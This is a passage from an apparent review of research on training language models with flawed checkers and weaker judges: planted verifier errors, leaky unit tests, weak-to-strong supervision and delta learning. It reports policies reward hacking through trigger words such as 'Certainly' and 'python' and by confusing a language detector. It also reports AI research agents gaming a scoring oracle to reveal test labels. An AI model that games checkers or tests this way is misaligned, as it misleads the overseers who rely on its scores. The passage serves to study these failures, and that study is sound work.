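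With whole-group errors, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of the clean run at error rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then fell substantially at 40%. The test had only 90 problems, and given the statistical uncertainty, the loss at the 20% rate could be as large as 2.9 points. The experiment also redrew the checker's errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards would usually get correct ones on the next pass, whereas real checkers tend to repeat their mistakes.

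Random errors can do much more harm under other training settings. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a drift penalty and none of the usual limits on step size. Restoring the limits recovered about six points in a short test. The drift penalty would account for some of the remaining loss, since random errors lower the final share of good answers when training includes such a penalty.

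### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors that depended on features of the answer. This let them study what happens when the policy influences the errors, which they couldn't have done by flipping rewards. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly and generate as many new ones as training needs, so no policy had to repeat a problem. The main policies were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 problems.

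The table gives the average share of 500 new problems that each policy solved in a single attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
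| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With random errors or wrongful rejections, the policy usually improved more slowly than in the clean run but ended close to it. But when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers at random, OLMo still trailed the clean run by 13.5 points after 500 steps.

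Even an extreme pattern of wrongful rejections only delayed learning. A checker that rejected every answer in English rejected almost everything at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector, and both became better at arithmetic. A policy can learn to get around such a checker only if the checker accepts some right answers. If a checker rejected every answer to one type of question, the policy would learn nothing from those questions.

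Wrongful acceptances did more harm. When the checker accepted any number close to the right one, the policy soon learned to give close answers. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every answer, so the answers in a group earned the same reward and the advantages were zero. Accuracy leveled off well above its starting point but far below the clean run. It also leveled off when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", but it fell to almost zero when the checker accepted any answer containing "python".

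With "Certainly", the policy opened its answer with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a program it had no way to run and then made up the output.

### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that the correct checker would have given the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose two of a policy's four answers are right, so the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +1/3. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others.

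To test how well this explains the outcomes, they trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
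| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct working. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start. "Reason step by" was common, and OLMo learned to repeat the prompt's instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was rarer, and it faded as OLMo learned to solve problems without it.

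The checker with the lower initial error rate produced the worse policy. Before training, at most about 15% of OLMo's wrong answers contained "reason step by", so the checker that accepted any answer with this phrase started with a J of about 0.85. The policy trained on it was right 2% of the time. The checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of only 0.5, but its policy was right 87% of the time. These results don't contradict the theorem of Rad and colleagues, which assumes random errors and therefore a constant J. With the trigger phrase, J drops to zero once every answer contains it, because the checker then accepts everything.

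Reducing the checker's error rate can make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues cut the range of accepted numbers in half, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below. The checker then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policy ended up less accurate, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided range taught it to overestimate or underestimate.

Whether a flaw is dangerous depends on the policy as well as the judge. The outcomes were similar in repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they changed with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. The Qwen model never wrote "python", so that flaw did no harm. But its accuracy collapsed with most versions of the checker that accepted nearby numbers, because it could already get close to the right number and getting closer earned little extra reward.

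Using the correct checker on some steps partly fixed the problem. One step in ten was enough to delay learning rather than leave it at a plateau, but the correct checker had to be used on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* has much the same design, but it studied errors that already existed in the tests instead of planting them. Its programming problems come with about three tests each, some of which let wrong programs pass. A later project had written about 100 additional tests per problem. One group of policies trained with the original tests and another with the additional ones. Both groups used the same 250 problems and the same settings. The study fixed its main question and success criteria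 in advance, and used the additional tests to score every policy on new problems.

The lenient tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, the policies trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, and the 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin set in advance. But both groups improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new problems of the same kind, so a loss of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of the gain.

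The lenient tests did reward bad code. A review of all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the additional tests found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the additional tests or the setup. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program had failed the additional tests, so training encouraged only those programs.

These errors seem to have done little damage because no single trick exploited them across problems. The wrong programs were real attempts to solve the problems, with different bugs. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. The models already made the same kinds of mistakes before training. When a group contained both right and wrong accepted programs, they earned equal rewards, so training did not favor the wrong ones.

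A check that took little compute showed, before training, which problems the errors would occur on. The study sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the problems flagged by this check failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The check couldn't show whether the errors would harm the policy. These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find a trick that these did not.

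### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, looked for a check that would show which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. They used seven language models as judges, each grading the policy's answers to mathematics problems against reference answers. Most of these judges sometimes accept text that contains no solution.

Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting policy wrote each known type of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates to get that type's exposure. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, a type that makes up 4% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time receives about six rewards per step. A type that makes up 0.3% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time receives less than one.

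In 12 of 36 training runs, the policy learned to exploit a flaw, and each time the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the correct flaw in six runs, and the starting frequency alone in two. In six more runs, chosen so that these two rates predicted different flaws, exposure predicted the correct one every time.

The judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's normal answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, compared with 93.3% for the model its developers built it from. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

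Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where the judge accepted few other answers. A worthless answer that it did accept therefore stood out from its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. Training reinforces a type of worthless answer only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. For the same reason, exposure predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits. Once one type of worthless answer has taken over, another type can displace it if the judge accepts that type even more often.

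This may also explain another result from the arithmetic experiments. When the checker accepted every answer containing "python", those answers scored as well as correct ones, so training did not push the policy back toward doing the arithmetic. When the checker accepted them 80% of the time, correct answers scored higher on average, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither policy exploited the flaw, and both learned almost as well as with a correct checker.

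The main weakness of the exposure experiment is that Lyu and colleagues had to train the policy to give worthless answers. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model were of a known worthless type, and it exploited no flaws in three control runs, so they added such answers to its fine-tuning data. The results are good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first when it can exploit several, but they don't show how often a policy would find one without this training. They also come from a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

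### Why some studies call noise harmless and others destructive

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Lv and colleagues. Zhu and Kang left the checking program alone and replaced right answers in the answer key with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself produced. Earlier work had found that this model learned almost as well from a key that was supposedly all wrong as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang rechecked that key and found that 16.4% of its "wrong" answers were right, often because they used a different notation or the problem had more than one solution.

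With those answers removed, a model trained on an entirely wrong key scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on a correct key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested box. Averaged over several tests, the gap grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the type of error. Reversing the rewards on a question encourages every wrong answer equally, while a wrong key encourages one particular mistake, in this case one the model already tended to make. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the model earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong key as from the correct one, because its own mistakes were easier to reproduce than right answers. This helps explain why even a small share of wrong keys did measurable harm.

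At higher error rates, however, the results are closer than the titles suggest. With half the key wrong, Zhu and Kang's model ended a little over 3 points below the clean run on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of rewards reversed, and didn't learn with 50% reversed. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the loss with. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the comparison with rewards for format alone implies that at most about nine points of the gain depended on a correct key, and the model lost a third of that when half the key was wrong. Lv and colleagues' loss of 3.8 points looks negligible next to a rise from 4.8% to 75.9%.

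Naturally occurring errors in answer keys can be just as damaging. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The lenient unit tests had lowered scores by less than a point. Those tests accepted some wrong programs but usually accepted the right ones too, so J on the affected problems was rarely negative. A wrong key rejects right answers and accepts a wrong one, which makes J negative on that question.

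### What carries over to preference judges

Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended requests, using reward models fitted to human ratings. GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers to 200 requests. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a win rate only 4 percentage points above its loss rate against the policy trained with a 75% accurate one, but 25 points above it against the policy trained with a 65% accurate one. Human evaluators broadly agreed. As in mathematics, a moderate loss of accuracy in the judge did little harm. However, the least accurate reward model also gave scores that were closer together, so its errors may not fully explain why its policy was weaker.

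Exploitable errors probably also play the same role in tasks without an answer key, because their effect depends on which answers the policy writes and which ones the judge rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in judges that graded answers against a list of criteria. Policies exploited six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit those less closely related to the task.

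The plateaus may not occur with a preference judge. In the arithmetic runs, a correct answer earned the highest possible reward, and learning stopped once the checker accepted everything. A judge that must choose the better of two answers always picks one. If it can no longer recognise real improvements, it will choose on other grounds, and training will continue to reinforce whatever it prefers. An error that would halt progress with a pass-or-fail checker could therefore make answers steadily worse with a preference judge. None of these experiments tested this.

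Open-ended tasks also lack a correct checker to show when true quality starts to fall. Lv and colleagues couldn't use their best reward model as the checker because the policy had trained against it and might have learned to fool it. They used GPT-4o and human evaluators instead, but these were too expensive to use during training, so they compared only the finished policies.

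## Training with a weaker judge and measuring the result independently

Experiments with planted errors can't show that a policy has become a better writer than its judge. Showing that requires a judge that can answer the prompts itself, a policy trained on its verdicts, and a measure of quality independent of the judge. The mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues and the Norwegian study both had all three, and the Norwegian policy beat its judge by a much wider margin.

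### The Norwegian experiment

Samuel and colleagues wanted a chat model for a language with few training conversations and no fluent chat model to copy. They started with NorMistral 11B, a version of Mistral Nemo further pretrained on Norwegian text. They trained it to respond to requests with one pass through 1,000 English conversations, then used reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts machine-translated into Norwegian. The chat version of Mistral Nemo graded every answer, and training compared each grade with those of the other answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does.

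For comparison, the researchers trained a second model by imitation. It started from the same checkpoint and used the same prompts, but learned from human-written English answers that a large translation model had turned into Norwegian.

Five native speakers then measured fluency by comparing pairs of answers. The policy, the imitation model and the judge each answered 100 new prompts, which gave three pairs per prompt and 300 in total. Each rater spent 15 to 20 hours comparing all 300 pairs. They considered only grammar, word choice and naturalness, not accuracy or completeness. The answer that more raters preferred won the pair.

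The policy won 91.8% of its comparisons with the judge and 67.5% of those with the imitation model. But the imitation model also won 87.5% of its comparisons with the judge, although Mistral Nemo played no part in its training. The policy and the imitation model shared NorMistral's Norwegian pretraining, which probably accounts for most of the policy's lead over its judge.

### Eight judges, one level of fluency

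Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with seven other judges. Native speakers had rated only the first policy, so the researchers used an automatic fluency scorer for the full set of policies. They also measured each judge's general ability on Norwegian writing tasks by the share of comparisons it won against Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.3 70B picking the winners.

| Judge | Judge's writing score | Judge's fluency | Trained policy's fluency |
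|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 29.7 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 70.4 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 20.2 | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43.5 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 59.9 | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.2 | 50.7 | 92.9 |

The judges' fluency ranged from 39 to 84, while all eight policies ended between 92 and 94, higher than even the most fluent judge. Judge fluency and policy fluency were almost uncorrelated (0.067).

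Samuel and colleagues also see no clear relation between the policy's fluency and the judges' other abilities. In their figures, however, the judge's general writing score correlates with the policy's fluency at about 0.77. Eight runs whose results differ by two points are too few to establish an effect, but they don't rule out a small one.

The scorer is a possible weak point. The researchers fine-tuned it from NorMistral, which is also the policy's base model, so the two may share biases about what sounds natural. Where the raters had a clear preference, the scorer agreed with them 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than a single rater agreed with the group. This agreement supports the overall ranking, but it is weaker support for differences of a point or two.

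### A strength that survived the judge

Samuel and colleagues conclude that their training preserves fluency but can't teach it, because the judge was not rewarding fluency. The grading instructions listed correctness, style, safety, reasoning and suitable length. The judge, Mistral Nemo, also received a human-written English reference answer for each prompt, so it could check whether a Norwegian answer covered the right points even if it missed a wrong preposition.

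Training with the judge did stop the policy from lapsing into English. The judge's instructions capped the score for English answers to Norwegian prompts at two points out of ten, and in the published samples the policy answered consistently in Norwegian after 50 steps. A judge can correct this fault without writing Norwegian well, as long as it recognises the language.

The training text affected the policy's fluency more than the choice of judge did. Replacing the 1,000 English conversations with machine-translated ones lowered the final policy's fluency from 94.2 to 91.0, a larger difference than that between the best and worst of the eight judges. Imitation depended even more on the source of the text, with students trained on the output of five different translation models scoring from 68.2 to 85.7.

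The mathematics study is better evidence that a policy can learn from a weaker judge, because its policy overtook the judge on the skill the judge rewarded.

### Labellers no larger than the policy

Training on a modest model's preferences predates the Norwegian study. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers in standard RLHF with a language model and asked people to compare the resulting policies. On three text-generation tasks, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels about as often as the one trained on human labels. According to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), the AI-trained policy also beat the supervised baseline when the labeller was the same size as the policy.

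Lee and colleagues report that the method worked even when the judge was the exact checkpoint from which the policy's training began. Any improvement over the starting policy therefore meant that the trained policy wrote better than its judge. They also found that having the judge grade outputs directly during reinforcement learning worked better than first fitting a reward model to its preferences. Samuel and colleagues adopted this direct grading.

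Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained student models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on choices between answers made by OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters. The students did about as well as students trained on human labels, and sometimes better. The labeller's size seemed to matter little. For a student with 1.3 billion parameters, labels from OPT-125M, a model of the student's own size and Llama-3-8B gave nearly the same results, and in some cases OPT-125M's labels were more useful than GPT-4's.

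Nobody would expect OPT-125M to write better answers than a model a hundred times its size, before or after training, so writing better answers than this judge means little. The comparison with human labels is more informative, but its meaning depends on how the small model learned to judge. Tao and Li had first fine-tuned OPT-125M on a portion of the human preferences, so it worked as a small reward model that extended people's choices to new pairs. The result is therefore partly about how few human labels are enough.

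### Weighting labels by confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tried to make better use of such labellers. Their labellers were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and they replaced each model's output layer with one that gives a single score. In the main experiments, they fitted the labeller to 30% of the human preferences in a dataset and had it label the remaining 70%. They trained students with up to 14 billion parameters on the new labels, using DPO or one of two variants.

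Each pair counts in proportion to the labeller's confidence. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the pair's weight is

2σ(Δ) − 1.

Pairs with equal scores get a weight of 0, pairs whose scores differ by 1 get 0.46, and pairs whose scores differ by 3 get 0.91. So the student learns mostly from pairs that the small model scores far apart.

The main measure was how often a student's answer scored higher than its starting model's answer. Averaged over three datasets, three training methods and two families of models, this happened 69.1% of the time with confidence weighting, compared with 65.8% for students trained on human labels for the same pairs. In separate tests, weighted students whose labeller had seen only 30% of the human labels did better than students trained on all of them in seven of eight cases.

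These scores came from pretrained reward models, and a second set from GPT-4 supported the same conclusion. The evaluation used no human ratings or answer keys. A student trained on human labels could be better by human standards and still score lower if the scoring model ranked responses somewhat differently than people do.

The comparison is further complicated by differences between the starting models. Before DPO, each student learned to imitate the chosen answers in its own training data, and those answers were chosen by the small model for one student and by people for the other. If the researchers scored each student against its own starting model, as their description suggests, a poorer start would make the later improvement look larger. Comparing the students directly avoids this problem. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, the reward model gave the higher score to the confidence-weighted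 version's answers more than half the time on all four datasets.

Most results also come from single runs. The paper reports scores of 73.3% in one comparison and 61.3% in another for what appears to be the same student, dataset and method. An average advantage of three points is small compared with that 12-point difference.

Afzali and colleagues reproduced Tao and Li's way of training the labeller and compared its choices with people's. On a combined dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the two small labellers agreed with people only 52.1% and 52.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a 13-billion-parameter student trained on such labels scored 56.7%, compared with 56.9% for one trained on human labels. Much of the improvement that the reward model measured seems not to have depended on which answers people preferred.

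The labellers that Afzali and colleagues trained agreed with people more often, about 65% of the time on average. Agreement rose only slightly with size, from 62.5% with half a billion parameters to 65.7% with seven billion, which suggests that the human choices are inconsistent and that no labeller could match them closely. So in this task, a model that is a much weaker writer is still almost as good a judge. It may also average out some of the inconsistency, as a reward model does with independent human errors.

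Training on a weaker labeller's preferences doesn't remove errors that the human labels share. Afzali and colleagues added harmful answers, marked as preferred, to the labeller's training data. As the share of these answers grew from 5% to 20%, the student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

### When the weak labeller has to judge new answers

The students in these experiments learned from answers that already existed. In online DPO, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, the judge instead labels new answers from the policy. Afzali and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy and found that their small judge failed.

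| Judge and training data | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Summarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Small labeller, existing answers | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Small labeller, policy's new answers | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Separate reward model, policy's new answers | 85.3% | 66.9% |

On the summarising task, the policy trained online with the small labeller lost to its starting model more often than it won. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference between the policy's answers and those in the old collection the labeller had learned from.

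Size can't be the explanation, because the separate reward model, which did far better, also had about half a billion parameters. Some of that model's lead may reflect preferences it shares with the reward model that measured the results. Still, the comparison suggests that a weak judge's training data can matter more than its size, in line with what Singh and colleagues found for judges fine-tuned on older writers' answers. It also limits what the success with existing answers can show, because a policy that moves well beyond its judge will eventually write answers unlike those the judge learned from.

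### How much of the gap a student recovers

The weak-to-strong experiments that Burns and colleagues began in 2023 compare the student with its judge more directly. In the preference version, a weak reward model learns from correct labels and then labels new pairs, which researchers use to train a stronger reward model. They then test both models on pairs with known labels. The student can be right more often than the judge that taught it, though the test measures only how well the models judge responses, not how well they write them.

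Burns and colleagues also introduced a measure of how much of its potential the student reaches. It compares the student with a ceiling, the same strong model trained on correct labels:

recovered share = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

If the judge is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 64% of the time has exceeded its judge but recovered only a fifth of the gap.

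Strong models trained on a weaker model's preference labels have usually recovered only a small share of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy they reach when trained on correct labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to teach Qwen3-4B-Base which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including plain training on the weak labels, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap.

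They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and about $18,000 of computing, the best method recovered 0.97.

The successful methods relied less on the teacher's labels and more on the student's existing knowledge. One, which recovered 0.93, first found a pattern inside the student that separated the two answers in each pair, without using any labels. It then used the teacher's labels to determine which side of the pattern meant "better", and gave more weight to examples where the label and the pattern agreed. Another method treated the labels as noisy measurements and combined them with the student's predictions from before training. Similarly, in Awano and Suzuki's theory, the weak model mainly indicates which part of its knowledge the student should use.

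The figure of 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting the test set. Some changed one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

Results on other tasks are a fairer test. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The researchers also tried another of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that asking the model for only a one-word choice was too crude a way to elicit its own preferences.

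The search also depended on correct labels, even though the student never trained on them, because every score the agents received came from comparing predictions with those labels. A developer whose only judge is the weak one could use the methods the agents found but could not have run the search.

### When the preferences change

A reward model has to judge answers to prompts that its training data didn't cover. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether students still outperform their teachers on such prompts. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which differ in prompts, answer style and labeling method. They trained each teacher and student on one dataset, then tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on the other two in the same category. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had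 8 billion.

Most of the students' gains didn't disappear, although the paper's title suggests that they do. With plain training on the weak labels, students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. Their average lead was 2.4 percentage points on those datasets, compared with 1.2 points on the familiar data.

How far a student led its teacher on its training dataset was a poor predictor of its lead on other datasets. One Llama student trained on UltraFeedback beat its teacher by 1.7 points on that dataset, 5.8 on a second and 0.6 on a third. The Qwen students fell behind their teachers on their training datasets in three of six cases but were ahead in nearly all tests on other datasets.

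The plain students' accuracy averaged 1.0 point below the ceiling on familiar data and 6.4 points below it on unfamiliar data. The researchers estimate that the weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 points of the larger shortfall. The rest would have remained with correct labels, because the datasets differ in what makes an answer good. A student can therefore exceed its judge and still perform poorly at judging the new task.

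Le and colleagues recovered part of the loss by penalising changes to the student's internal representations during training. This raised the average lead to 2.3 points on familiar data and 3.4 on unfamiliar data. If the lead comes largely from features the student learned in pretraining, protecting those features should help. One student still scored 2.6 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

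Their results also show why the recovered share can mislead. On one harmlessness dataset, a Qwen student beat its teacher by 0.8 points, which was roughly 1,000% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. That gap was so small that almost any gain would have produced a very large percentage.

### A weak model as critic

A judge that is too weak to tell whether an answer is right may still be able to point out something worth checking. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model this way. The strong model answers, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it in light of the comment.

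The first experiments involved no training. With comments from Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 went from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. On difficult science questions, the gain was 1.5 points. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% itself, and its comments helped Qwen3-8B solve 45 instead of 43.

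Much of this may come from having a second try. The experiments had no condition in which the strong model revised its answer without a comment, or with a comment of its own. In a similar condition, the researchers reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With 16 attempts per IFEval prompt, at least one answer was right 88.0% of the time with these bad comments, 90.8% with the ordinary ones and 77.8% with no revision. Most of the gain on IFEval therefore didn't depend on the comments being good. On the science questions, however, the bad comments removed the whole benefit.

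Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the comments. In each round, it wrote eight answers per question, the weak model commented on each, and the strong model revised them. The researchers kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The strong model then learned to make the same next-word predictions without the comment as it would have made with it.

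On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell to 39.3% after ten. The researchers identified each peak using the same questions on which they report accuracy, so both peaks are biased upward.

These gains were measured with answer keys and programs, which are more independent than a reward model's score. But correct answers were also used in training, to choose which comments to keep. A policy trained only on its own correct revisions, without the weak critic, might have improved as much. The study doesn't include that comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the weak critic and how much from the check for correct answers.

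## Learning from pairs of weak answers and from weak teachers

A weak model can also help train a stronger one by supplying answers, without judging or commenting on anything. Suppose two related small models answer the same prompt, and a developer marks the larger one's answer as chosen and the smaller one's as rejected, without anyone reading either. This assumes that the larger model usually writes the better answer, which can be true even when the policy would have written something better than both.

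In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta"), even if imitating the better answer would make the policy worse.

### Imitation and DPO on the same weak answers

Their first test used UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from many models with ratings from GPT-4. They removed every answer from models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained Llama models on the rest. Some learned to imitate the chosen answer in each pair, and others trained on both answers with DPO.

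Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training, compared with 56.1 when trained by imitation and 64.5 when trained with DPO. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 57.8 and reached 54.0 with imitation and 59.0 with DPO. GPT-4's ratings determined which answer in each pair was better, so only the answers in this test were weak, not the judge.

Geng and colleagues next tested training without a strong judge. The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 50,000 prompts, and they marked its answers as chosen and those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama as rejected, so no chosen answer was better than what the policy could already write. DPO raised the policy's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7 and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 points could be chance, but the three results are in the order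 the hypothesis predicts.

### A direction with no stopping point

A toy experiment produced a much larger effect. The researchers defined quality as the number of bold section headings and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers with fixed numbers of them. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings in chosen answers | Headings in rejected answers | Headings per answer after training |
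|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

The policy trained to prefer three headings to two wrote 81, although no answer in its training data had more than three. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the difference within the pairs must have caused the increase.

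This policy improved enormously by the researchers' definition, but it turned nearly every word into a heading, which no reader would want. A preference for three headings over two fits both "more is always better" and "three is ideal", and the training data can't distinguish between them. The DPO loss doesn't set a stopping point either, because it keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected answers widens. Someone who wanted about three headings would have done better with imitation.

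### Matching a recipe that used GPT-4o

Geng and colleagues then tried the method on Tülu 3, a full, open training recipe for chat models. In the original recipe, strong models answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers kept the prompts and the starting policy but replaced the answers with pairs from small Qwen 2.5 models, always preferring the larger model's answer. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks and the scores on two of them, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and the harder MATH.

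| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (8B) | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 41.6 |
| Policy trained on 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 |
| Policy trained on 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 |
| Policy trained on Tülu 3's pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 |

Training on the weak pairs worked as well as training on the original ones, and the policy finished an average of 5.9 points above the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote its chosen answers. On MATH, however, the Qwen model was far better than the policy before and after training, so its MATH answers weren't weak. More than a third of the gain in the average score also came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a language model.

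The run with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model is better evidence that a policy can improve on its sources. On GSM8K, which has an answer key, the model that wrote the chosen answers scored almost ten points lower than the starting policy, yet the policy improved by 3.8 points.

The rule of preferring the larger model was a good judge. It agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs, and relabelling them with GPT-4o's preferences slightly lowered the average, to 62.9.

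Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between the two answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then changed little as it widened further. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered little once it reached the policy's own level. But training the policy to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left it worse than it started. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the policy's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one discourages good behaviour.

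### Why the difference can point the right way

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for linear classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions. Their model represents the correct rule, the student and the two teachers as directions in a space with many dimensions. A classifier's error rate is its angle to the correct direction divided by 180 degrees, so a student that is right 80% of the time is off by 36 degrees.

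For each question, the better teacher's label is the chosen one and the worse teacher's label is the rejected one. Training raises the log-probability of the first and lowers that of the second. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. Averaged over all questions, each step moves the student along

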